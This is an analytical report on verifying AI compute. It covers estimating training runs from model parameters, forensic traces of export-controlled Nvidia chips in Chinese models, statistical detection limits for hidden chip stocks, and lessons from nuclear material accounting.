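A developer that copies others may also need fewer experiments, which would leave more computing for the final run. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found it at MiniMax but not clearly at Z.ai. They consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error ranges. The possibility still matters when estimating training runs from chip counts, because a group that already knows what works could carry out an unusually large run with a modest number of chips.

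### Working backwards from a published model

Sometimes an analyst has the finished model and wants to know how much computing it took. For most language models, a good approximation is:

**Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula should include only the *active* parameters.

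A hypothetical model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2,600 H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. If its developer is known to have 1,000 H100s, it must have used other chips, taken longer, or started from somebody else's model. An analyst who mistakenly used all the parameters would get 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and might accuse the developer of hiding a huge data centre.

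The method works well when the developer discloses the inputs. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026), Will DePue applied it to DeepSeek-V3 and estimated 2,000 to 2,500 chips, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed.

The estimate is proportional to the number of training tokens, which developers often do not disclose. Outsiders can try to infer that number from the model's performance, but performance depends on more than computing. Better algorithms get the same performance from a smaller run, as does distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The stronger model was trained on someone else's chips, so a good score may reflect a large run at a different company.

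Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is in a dispute of this kind. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). The article also puts K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, but that figure is of little use in the formula without the number of active parameters.

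Applying the formula to every release as if it were trained from scratch would also count some runs two or three times, because developers sometimes build new releases on older models. Unemployment Labs found that Kimi K2.7-Code was built on the parameters of an older model, and that Kimi K3.1-Pro may be K3 with some additional training.

The calculation also requires a model that outsiders can examine. If a developer keeps its model private, outsiders can't count its parameters or compare its scores, so the absence of a published model is not evidence that no training run took place. If the developer sells access but doesn't release the parameters, outsiders can test the model's performance but have to guess its size.

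### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Published parameters can also contain evidence of the type of chip used. Before training, a developer fills a new model with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The exact numbers also depend on the chip, including how many processor cores it has. Training changes these numbers but doesn't completely erase the original pattern.

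DePue recovered traces of these initial values from published models and searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that would reproduce them. The traces in six models released by four Chinese companies since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which American rules bar from sale to China without a licence. Those in earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation. The table gives the study's estimates of how many chips each run needed, assuming that the developer trained the model on the type of hardware that generated the initial values. It omits Kimi K3.1-Pro, which shares K3's seed.

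| Model | Matching chips | Processor cores | Chips, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | 148 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | 152 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 | 152 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | B200 or B300 | 148 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | GB200 or GB300 | 152 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

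The evidence about the hardware is very strong. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation, and in a search this large, the best match produced by chance should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, and DePue reproduced the matches for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on real Blackwell chips. The only known alternative is specially configured AMD hardware, which is also restricted. The study rules it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and finds it very unlikely for the others.

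The inference that Blackwell chips also trained the model is weaker. Generating the random initial values takes a tiny fraction of the computing, so a company could do that on a few Blackwell chips and train the model on other hardware. There is no obvious reason to do so, and the simplest explanation is that Blackwell chips were used for both. Still, as Unemployment Labs rightly says, the match supports this explanation without proving it.

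The study does not show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke the law. A model trained on rented chips in Malaysia would carry the same trace as one trained on smuggled chips in Shanghai. Training on the rented chips was generally legal before the American rule change of November 19, 2026.

A chip count would probably have missed the Kimi K3 training run. If the estimate for Kimi K3 uses 16-bit speeds, the run took roughly 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and far below the American one. About 6,000 H800s could have done the same work in the same time, and Chinese companies officially held the equivalent of more than a million H100s, so the totals would not have looked wrong.

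### Moonshot's disputed servers

American officials had already accused Moonshot of using Blackwell chips. Kratsios wrote in July that the company "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). DePue's result for K3 fits this accusation, although it cannot distinguish a GB300 from a GB200. Buying the servers would normally have required a licence, but renting them in Thailand might not have.

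Financing records that Bloomberg obtained in November, summarised in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), are more specific about location. According to the records, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, partly with a 200 million yuan bank loan, pledging the servers and the Moonshot contract as security.

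Moonshot disputes the records. It says it has no business relationship with the owner and neither took part in nor approved the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Somebody could have corrected an error or removed an embarrassing fact.

The records are better evidence about the servers than about the tenant, because a bank that accepts servers as security has a reason to check that they exist, and a borrower has a reason to name an impressive customer. If the B300s are in Qingyang, exporting them to China required an American licence, but Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained one. The records also do not show how the drinks company got the servers. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, say they do not do business with the companies involved.

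Even if the records are accurate, these chips did not train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 in July, before the reported contract, and K3's trace matches a chip with 152 cores, while the B300 has 148. The rental is also too small. At eight chips per server, it covers 256 chips, about a tenth of the study's best estimate for K3. Those chips would need about 15 months to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

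Moonshot also tried to rent chips in Europe, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). Later that month, after the United States announced its rule on remote access, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot therefore had a plausible lawful route to Blackwell chips when it trained K3, but the trace in the model cannot show whether it took that route.

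## How large a hidden run must be to show up

A chip count that misses a run the size of Kimi K3's might still reveal a larger one. The smallest run an analyst can detect depends on the errors in the two totals being compared and on how many false alarms the analyst will accept.

### The detection limit

Suppose one total comes from chip sales and the other from owners' declarations. If the owners have declared every chip, the residual should be zero, but errors in both totals will push it up or down. The typical size of a total's error is its *standard error*, written σ. If the two errors are independent, they partly cancel:

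**Error of the residual = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)**

With standard errors of 3,000 and 4,000 chips, for example, the residual has a standard error of 5,000 chips rather than 7,000.

The analyst then chooses a threshold for raising an alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), chance alone will push the residual more than 1.645 standard errors above zero 5 percent of the time. A threshold at that level therefore produces false alarms in 5 percent of honest cases. A hidden quantity exactly as large as the threshold would escape half the time, because errors are as likely to shrink the residual as to enlarge it. For it to escape only 5 percent of the time, it must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors:

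**Detection limit = (1.645 + 1.645) × error of the residual ≈ 3.3 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²)**

The table applies this formula at three scales. The error rates are illustrative.

| Comparison | Size of each total | Standard error of each total | Error of the residual | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 22 million H100e | 5% | 1.6 million | 5.1 million |
| One country, from trade statistics | 400,000 H100e | 10% | 57,000 | 186,000 |
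| One audited country | 100,000 chips | 1% | 1,400 | 4,700 |

The global limit is about as large as Google's holdings at the end of 2025. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29,000 H100s 100 days, and hiding that many chips would raise the chance of a global alarm only from 5.0 to 5.2 percent. In the audited country, 29,000 missing chips would be six times the limit and almost certain to trigger an alarm. Even if the developer needed only 12,000 chips because it used GB200s, the shortfall would be well above the limit.

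A 5 percent error is optimistic for worldwide totals. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales span a twofold range, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 20 percent. If both global totals were that uncertain, the detection limit would be about 20 million H100e, nearly every AI chip in the example. Nvidia's total sales are known more accurately, but no comparably accurate total exists for the chips that owners have.

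The world also has far more chips now than at the end of 2025, when it had about 20 million H100e. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the total would reach 66 million by the end of 2026. That is probably too high, because growth has slowed since a surge in 2023, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, which would imply about 52 million.

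If the world had 50 million H100e and the errors were still 5 percent, the detection limit would be about 12 million H100e. The limit grows with the world's stock of chips, while the legal thresholds stay at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Unless the totals become more accurate, global accounting gets worse each year at finding a run of a given size.

### Errors that the totals share

The formula above assumes independent errors. If they are correlated, it becomes:

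**Error of the residual = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)**

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors, from −1 to 1. A positive correlation makes the residual more precise. With ρ = 0.8, the global limit in the first example would fall from 5.1 million to 2.3 million H100e.

Whether this improvement is real depends on why the errors are correlated. If both totals use the same factor to convert Blackwell chips into H100e, a mistake in the factor changes both by similar amounts and mostly cancels. But if an analyst derived one total from the other, any chips missing from the first will also be missing from the second. Epoch AI's ownership figures, for example, cannot serve as an independent second total. Their "Other" category is the remainder, so sales minus ownership would be zero however many chips were hidden.

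Errors distort a total more when the estimates in it share them. Suppose 100 owners have 1,000 chips each, and an analyst's estimate for each owner is off by 10 percent. If the errors are independent, the total is off by only about 1 percent. If they all come from one wrong assumption about chip prices, the total is still off by 10 percent, and adding more owners estimated the same way won't reduce the error.

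### The effect of a month's delay

Two accurate records can disagree because they refer to different dates. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, it grows about 10.5 percent a month, so a record that is one month behind understates a stock of 22 million H100e by 9.5 percent, or about 2.1 million. With 2.6-fold annual growth, the error would still be nearly 8 percent.

Published estimates already include delays of this kind. Josh You estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but, assuming chips take three months to go into service, were operating only about 16 million. The difference of 4 million is almost as large as the global detection limit, and the delay could explain all of it without any chips being hidden.

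While the stock is growing, a delay always pushes the residual in the same direction, so the analyst should correct for it before applying the formula. But the delay has to be estimated, and with 2.6-fold annual growth, a two-week mistake in that estimate produces an error of almost 4 percent, which is most of the 5 percent allowed for each global total.

Timing matters even more in an audit. If the country's chip stock grew 3.3-fold a year and its import records were a month behind the inspectors' count, the two would differ by about 10,000 chips, twice the detection limit. Inspectors would need to count the chips at every site as of the same date and list the shipments in transit on that day.

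### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have used this kind of accounting for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, calls the residual *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

**MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory**

At plants that handle countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result requires investigation. At plants that process powders and liquids, some MUF is normal because measurements are imperfect. Inspectors combine the errors in the four terms into a standard error for MUF. The IAEA expects this standard error to be about 0.2 percent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 percent at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel.

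They compare these errors with the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear weapon. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) applies this to Japan's Rokkasho plant, whose design capacity is about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. A 1 percent error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

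The detection limit is larger still. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT that put it at 246 kilograms for Rokkasho with yearly inventories, enough for more than 30 weapons. Miller used the same factor of 3.29 as the formula for chips. With the measurement error this limit implies, removing 8 kilograms would trigger an alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if nothing were missing.

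Inspectors found a large discrepancy at a fuel plant in Tokai, also in Japan. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, plutonium powder began sticking to the insides of its glove boxes, the sealed chambers where workers handle the material. Officials had expected about 1.5 kilograms per box, but three boxes held a total of about 43 kilograms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*.

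By 1994, the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kilograms. The operator had an instrument that measured plutonium inside the boxes, but Lyman puts its error at about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 8 kilograms had gone elsewhere. It asked the operator to cut open the boxes, remove the plutonium and measure it directly.

The operator refused until an American advocacy group made the discrepancy public. It then shut the plant and spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment. By November 1996 the material unaccounted for was below 10 kilograms, which could still be more than one significant quantity.

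The IAEA's public account was more reassuring. According to a British minister's reply in Parliament (Hansard 1994), the agency stated in May 1994 that the material was under full safeguards and had never been missing. The two accounts are compatible if inspectors were fairly sure where the plutonium was but could not measure it accurately enough to rule out a small theft.

Accounting can find a real loss if it is large enough. In 2005 Thorp, a British plant, discovered that a pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The accounting department noticed the discrepancy before the safety instruments revealed the leak, but by then the pipe had been leaking for eight months. The target for detecting the loss of a single significant quantity was one month.

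Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium. Shoman (2024) notes in *MAPIT User's Guide*, a manual for nuclear accounting software, that no measurement except counting is completely accurate. Inspectors can count chips and check their serial numbers, so the 1 percent error in the audited country would come mainly from unlisted sites and bad paperwork. These errors could be much smaller than 1 percent in a well-run audit, but they could also be larger, and better measuring instruments would not reduce them.

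### When most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are genuine depends partly on the *base rate*, which is how common hidden projects are among the cases an analyst checks. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent therefore does not mean that 95 percent of alarms are genuine.

Suppose an analyst makes 200 checks like the one in the audited country, and only two of the cases contain a hidden project. The table shows the results at three false-alarm rates, assuming that the method finds 95 percent of hidden projects and that each project is as large as the detection limit in its row.

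| False-alarm rate | Detection limit | Expected false alarms | Expected genuine alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,700 chips | 9.9 | 1.9 | 16% |
| 1% | 5,600 chips | 2.0 | 1.9 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 6,700 chips | 0.2 | 1.9 | 91% |

If trade discrepancies followed a normal distribution, raising the threshold by 43 percent would eliminate almost all the false alarms. But real discrepancies include many more extreme values, such as the sevenfold ones in Fisman and Wei's data. An analyst should therefore estimate the false-alarm rate from trade where nobody has reason to hide anything, such as ordinary servers traded between two countries without export controls.

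Another option is to keep the 5 percent threshold and check every alarm against a second source with unrelated errors. If that source has the same error rates, about 0.5 of the 9.9 false alarms and 1.8 of the 1.9 genuine ones would pass the check. The share of alarms that are genuine would rise from 16 to 78 percent.

Nuclear inspectors also have to balance missed detections against false alarms. In 1977 an advisory group recommended that the IAEA aim to detect 90 to 95 percent of diversions, with a false alarm rate below 5 percent. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that these were provisional guidelines, not requirements. Kuperman and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms may lead plant operators to ignore them or even switch off the detection systems.

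Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as the public does with airport security. The comparison works for an audited country, where inspectors can respond to an alarm by recounting the chips at a few sites, but not for a global residual, where an alarm doesn't indicate which country or company to inspect.

Inspectors also need some idea of the base rate to interpret a discrepancy they cannot fully explain. In January 2003, Japan reported that another plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977. The IAEA acknowledged that past measurements of the plant's waste had been inadequate but remained confident that no one had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003).

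By April, the government had reduced the discrepancy to 59 kilograms and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). It attributed most of the difference to liquid waste and radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could have calculated those amounts so precisely. Even 59 kilograms is more than seven significant quantities, so the IAEA's confidence must have rested partly on other evidence, such as its monitoring of the plant and Japan's record of cooperation. An unexplained gap of the same size would be more worrying in a less cooperative country.

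### What each scale of accounting can detect

Global totals can reveal missing chips only when millions are missing. A hidden stock just below the 5.1 million limit could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 14 hours, if all the chips could work on one model. Even a second stock as large as Chinese companies' official holdings, 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, would probably go unnoticed.

Trade statistics for one country might reveal sustained extra capacity if it were very large. With 10 percent errors, the detection limit is 186,000 H100e, about twice the capacity that ByteDance was reportedly deploying in Malaysia. Analysts would have several chances to find such capacity because it would persist from year to year, but more data would help only if they contained new information.

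If inspectors count the audited country's chips every month for a year while the stock stays roughly constant, the error in the average count falls from 1,000 chips to about 290. But the import total contains the same past shipments every month, so its error stays at 1,000, and the detection limit falls only from 4,700 to about 3,400. Shoman cites similar work by the nuclear statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech showing that more frequent balances don't necessarily improve detection and can reduce it.

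An audit can find several thousand missing chips, which is enough to prevent some runs but not others. A developer that hid 4,700 H100s would need about 20 months to reach 10^26 FLOP but only about two months to reach 10^25. Inspectors must also find all the sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that nuclear inspections designed for declared plants repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon.

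None of these comparisons can detect a single run on declared chips, because the chips are in both totals and the residual is zero. An analyst would have to compare records of use instead. A 100-day run on 29,000 chips uses as much computing as 7,900 chips running all year. If the country's 100,000 chips were all busy and two independent records of their use each had a 5 percent error, the detection limit would be about 23,000 chips running all year, so the run would probably go undetected. With errors of 1 percent it would be detectable, but existing estimates of how developers divide their computing are far less accurate than that.

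## Which assumptions fail when the activity is deliberately hidden

The detection limits above are based on the assumption that errors in the records are accidental, and so are as likely to enlarge a residual as to shrink it. Someone hiding a project may falsify records to shrink the residual.

Economists who study profit shifting rarely have to measure deliberately hidden activity. A company that moves $100 million to Ireland saves tax only if its Irish subsidiary reports the money as profit, and the arrangement is often legal. A developer who hides a training run, however, still gets the finished model even if no public account records the run correctly. Chip and electricity suppliers normally record the income from their sales, but no one has to record who used the chips or for what. Whether the suppliers' records are enough to estimate hidden computing depends on several assumptions that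 are safer for taxes and trade than for computing.

### Independent and truthful records

Two records are worth comparing only if different people made them from different information. Tørsløv and colleagues could check Irish profits against an American survey because the two statistical offices collect their data separately. Chip sellers and buyers normally keep separate books too, but they can cooperate. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the US Justice Department has accused employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent them on to China. If the accusation is true, the seller's employees were directing the buyer's orders, so the two companies' invoices would have matched.

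Estimates can also share sources. Epoch AI estimates smuggling to China in two ways, from chips that left legitimate supply chains and from sales on the Chinese grey market. Some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence, so the rough agreement between the two estimates supports them less than it would if the evidence were independent.

Comparing export and import records requires at least one side to be truthful, even if the two sides keep their records separately. Fisman and Wei could rely on Hong Kong's exporters, but for restricted chips the Chinese importers are more credible, partly because selling the chips isn't illegal within China. If neither side is truthful, the comparison can miss a shipment or suggest unreported exports that never took place.

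A seller's records can be right about how many chips it shipped but wrong about their use, because the seller may know only what the buyer said. *What is Megaspeed* (Ng, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, whose chips Nvidia struggled to count, is under investigation over suspected false declarations linked to server purchases. If a buyer lied only about who would use its servers, an analyst could still use the seller's records to count chips, but not to identify users.

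### Coverage and classification

AI chips have no equivalent of the surveys of foreign-controlled companies, which reach nearly every such company in the countries that run them. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because the data have limited coverage and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Coverage is also better for ownership than for location. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e (78 percent) to the companies that own them, but only 15 percent to specific data centres.

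A sales total that leaves out some chips makes the residual too small, so a hidden project can escape notice. An incomplete list of owners makes the residual too large, and the excess can look like a hidden project.

Customs codes are more reliable when tariffs differ between products, because officers then have a reason to check them. Even so, Chinese importers relabelled goods to pay lower tariffs, and the seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport show that some exporters relabel AI servers to avoid controls. An analyst can guard against this by using a wider category, so that a server declared as a component still counts. The widest is the World Trade Organization's list of AI-related products, but the Federal Reserve notes that it has roughly 100 product lines and includes a substantial share of goods unrelated to AI.

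A wider category creates a different problem. Suppose it contains $10 billion of trade and the records are accurate to within 5 percent. The error is then $500 million, the price of about 1,800 AI servers at $280,000 each. A category with $1 billion of servers and the same percentage error would be accurate to within about 180 servers, but it would miss every server that an exporter had relabelled. (These figures are illustrative.)

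Honestly classified trade can also cause false alarms, for example when a factory imports parts and exports finished servers. The Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES reports that components for many server models go from China to Malaysia for final assembly.

### Benchmarks and timing

The profit-to-wage ratio of local companies is a fairly stable benchmark that no single multinational can change much, but benchmarks for computing are much less stable. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that training algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, and an analyst still looking for a cluster of the old size would miss the smaller one. If residents start using more computing for each dollar they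 spend, an outdated benchmark instead makes ordinary domestic demand look like unreported foreign use.

A state can also falsify the benchmark. In the earlier host-country example, each billion dollars of residents' spending on cloud and AI services accounted for 25,000 H100e. If the statistical office published spending of $4.4 billion instead of the true $2.4 billion, all 50,000 H100e of unreported computing would disappear from the estimate. Hiding shifted profits this way is more expensive. With a benchmark of 40 cents of profit per dollar of wages, a company would have to report an extra $2.50 of wages to hide each dollar of profit, and its payroll-tax bill might rise.

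Timing matters less for taxes than for chips, because companies file accounts every year and a payment missing from one year's accounts usually appears in the next. Chips often take about three months to go into service. If owners in a country have bought 400,000 H100e and the stock is growing 2.6-fold a year, a three-month delay means about 85,000 are not yet running. An analyst who allows for the delay could overlook a hidden stock of that size, and one who doesn't will mistake chips awaiting installation for hidden ones.

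Waiting three months doesn't show whether missing chips are hidden or just late to start running, because by then another batch will be late. The analyst has to track each quarter's deliveries separately and check whether those chips ever start running. This requires serial numbers or at least delivery dates, because totals don't separate one quarter's chips from another's.

### When people respond to the measurement

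Tørsløv and colleagues used data from 2015, when companies had no reason to adjust their wages to influence an academic estimate. Companies do respond to rules, however. Germany can tax interest and royalties paid to Bermuda, but EU treaties prevent it from taxing the same payments to Luxembourg. A company can avoid the German tax by sending the money to Luxembourg first, as long as it keeps a minimal level of real activity there. If tax authorities used the profit-to-wage ratio to choose whom to audit, companies would have a reason to move some employees to havens.

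According to Baker, no state has tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The inspections may well have deterred cheating at declared plants, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons by building secret facilities while those safeguards were in force.

Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to take place in a few large data centres if there are no restrictions, but they think a developer evading a ban might spread the work across many smaller ones. An analyst who tested a method on today's data centres could therefore overestimate how well it would work under a treaty.

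Honest companies also react to enforcement, which can cause false alarms. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the data-centre company DayOne ended its relationship with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, after the United States put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist. If a tenant in that position has to move its servers, the next count at the old site will show a sudden loss of chips that smuggling did not cause.

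### Three actors with different reasons to hide

A Chinese company that rented servers in Malaysia before November 2026 could generally do so legally and had little reason to falsify anything. The servers appear in trade statistics, and DIGITIMES says shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines are closely tied to Chinese cloud companies' plans for data centres abroad. Most errors have ordinary causes, such as payments made through a billing centre in another country. An analyst who finds unexplained computing should therefore first suspect a mistake in matching payments to tenants. The American licence requirement has since given some tenants a reason to be less open.

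A company that hides its activity from regulators can falsify its own records but few others. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and investigators have not established that it did any, but their approach shows which records they consider useful. Neither the US nor Malaysia has to rely on the company's own account of its stock. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether chips imported by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary, left the country again.

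Physical checks can contradict paper records, but they may not explain the difference. Soeriaatmadja (2026) reports in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* that police tracing Nvidia chips at the FBI's request found racks but no AI chips. The empty racks suggest that no one ever installed the chips there, but they don't show whether the chips failed to arrive, went to another site or left the country.

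When a state controls its customs office, statistics and chip factories, analysts have to rely on foreign records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that chip sales records provide some assurance even against secret government projects, because these projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This argument is plausible for a state that depends on imported chips, but not for one that makes its own.

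For domestic chips, an analyst can look further up the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They consider it infeasible today to build a secret factory that could produce frontier AI chips, but the state could instead run a known factory and understate its output. Foreign suppliers' sales of memory and machines would limit how much output it could hide.

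The table shows how the main identities hold up in the three cases.

| Identity | Company renting openly | Company concealing its use | State controlling its own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold = chips owned + chips retired | Usable | Sales usable; owner's count doubtful | Only foreign sales usable |
| Chip stock of the host country | Usable | Imports usually usable; exports and closing stock doubtful | Balances on paper, so uninformative |
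| One country's exports = another's imports | Usable, with ordinary gaps | Usable unless both traders lie | Only the partner's record usable |
| Tenant's payments = landlord's receipts | Usable if someone traces the billing | Total usable; tenant's identity doubtful | Doubtful if the state controls either party |
| Electricity supplied = electricity metered + losses | Usable | Usable if the utility is independent | Only outside observation usable |

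The middle column applies to a company with no accomplices. If its chip supplier or landlord helps it hide the activity, the last column is a closer fit.

### How costly consistent falsification is

Defenders of these methods often argue that hiding a large project requires too many consistent lies. Baker and colleagues note that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so their suppliers' documents could also help reveal a hidden data centre.

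History provides some support for this defence, even when a state is doing the hiding. Baker describes how Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents said that the barite was for acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a nuclear reactor. Requiring declarations can therefore help even if they are false, because detailed lies are easier to disprove.

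Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, describes a test of grid-side monitoring on thousands of hidden cannabis-growing sites in British Columbia. By the early 2010s, the growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80 percent. The growers could bypass their own meters but had no control over the utility's equipment further up the line. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s with cooling.

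BC Hydro had an unusual advantage because it owned both sets of meters and was losing money to the thieves. The records relevant to hidden computing belong to customs offices, tax authorities, banks and chip companies, which rarely compare them. In the Super Micro case, the indictment alleges that the front company could not have stored or used the servers it was ordering. Neither its orders nor its data-centre space looked wrong on its own, but anyone who compared the two could have seen the mismatch.

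The defence also depends on how independent the record-keepers are. Suppose five organisations each have a 20 percent chance of exposing a false entry (an illustrative figure). If they act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 67 percent. If all five follow instructions from the same government, the chance may be close to 20 percent. Relatedly, Scher and Thiergart expect companies to be more law-abiding than states and more likely to have whistleblowers.

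Small projects may not require consistent lies, because ordinary errors in the totals are enough to hide them. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight H100s, the total would be about 7,300 chips, or 4 percent of the detection limit for a country whose trade statistics have 10 percent errors. An analyst working from national totals would almost certainly miss such a shipment, although a prosecutor with invoices can find it.

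### Ranges instead of single estimates

When an analyst can't assume that every record is true, the data may still limit the hidden quantity to a range, which statisticians call partial identification. *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Manski and Horowitz, 1995) showed that analysts can often calculate such a range even when errors in the data rule out a single answer.

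Suppose that 30 percent of a country's server declarations list AI servers and that up to 10 percent of all the declarations are false. The true share of AI servers could be anywhere from 20 to 40 percent, with the extremes reached if every false declaration is wrong in the same direction. An analyst could narrow the range to 22–33 percent by assuming that false declarations are unrelated to what is in the boxes, which would make the true ones representative. That assumption fails here because smugglers have more reason to lie about AI servers than about ordinary ones. If every false declaration describes an AI server as something else, the range is 30–40 percent.

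The same reasoning applies to the stock of chips. In an invented country, foreign sellers have delivered 500,000 H100e, customs has recorded exports of 60,000, and owners declare 370,000. The analyst's best guess is that owners have retired 40,000. The residual is then:

**500,000 − 60,000 − 40,000 − 370,000 = 30,000 H100e**

Each row of the table keeps the doubts from the rows above it and adds another.

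| What the analyst no longer assumes | Lowest possible hidden stock | Highest possible hidden stock |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all records are true and complete) | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Retirements are known (they could be 20,000 to 60,000) | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Exports are correct (up to 40,000 more may have left, and up to 30,000 of those recorded may have stayed) | 0 | 80,000 |
| Sellers' records include all arrivals (smugglers may have brought in up to 50,000 more) | 0 | 130,000 |
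| Declared chips are where their owners say (up to 10 percent may be elsewhere) | 0 | 167,000 |
| Any domestic record is true (inspectors have counted 250,000 chips themselves) | 0 | 300,000 |

The lower bound on hidden chips falls to zero if the analyst doubts the export records, because all the missing chips could be abroad. Better records from other countries could restore it. If trading partners' import data showed that no more than 5,000 chips could have left undeclared, the rest of the missing chips, at least 5,000, would have to be hidden in the country, as long as the other records were sound.

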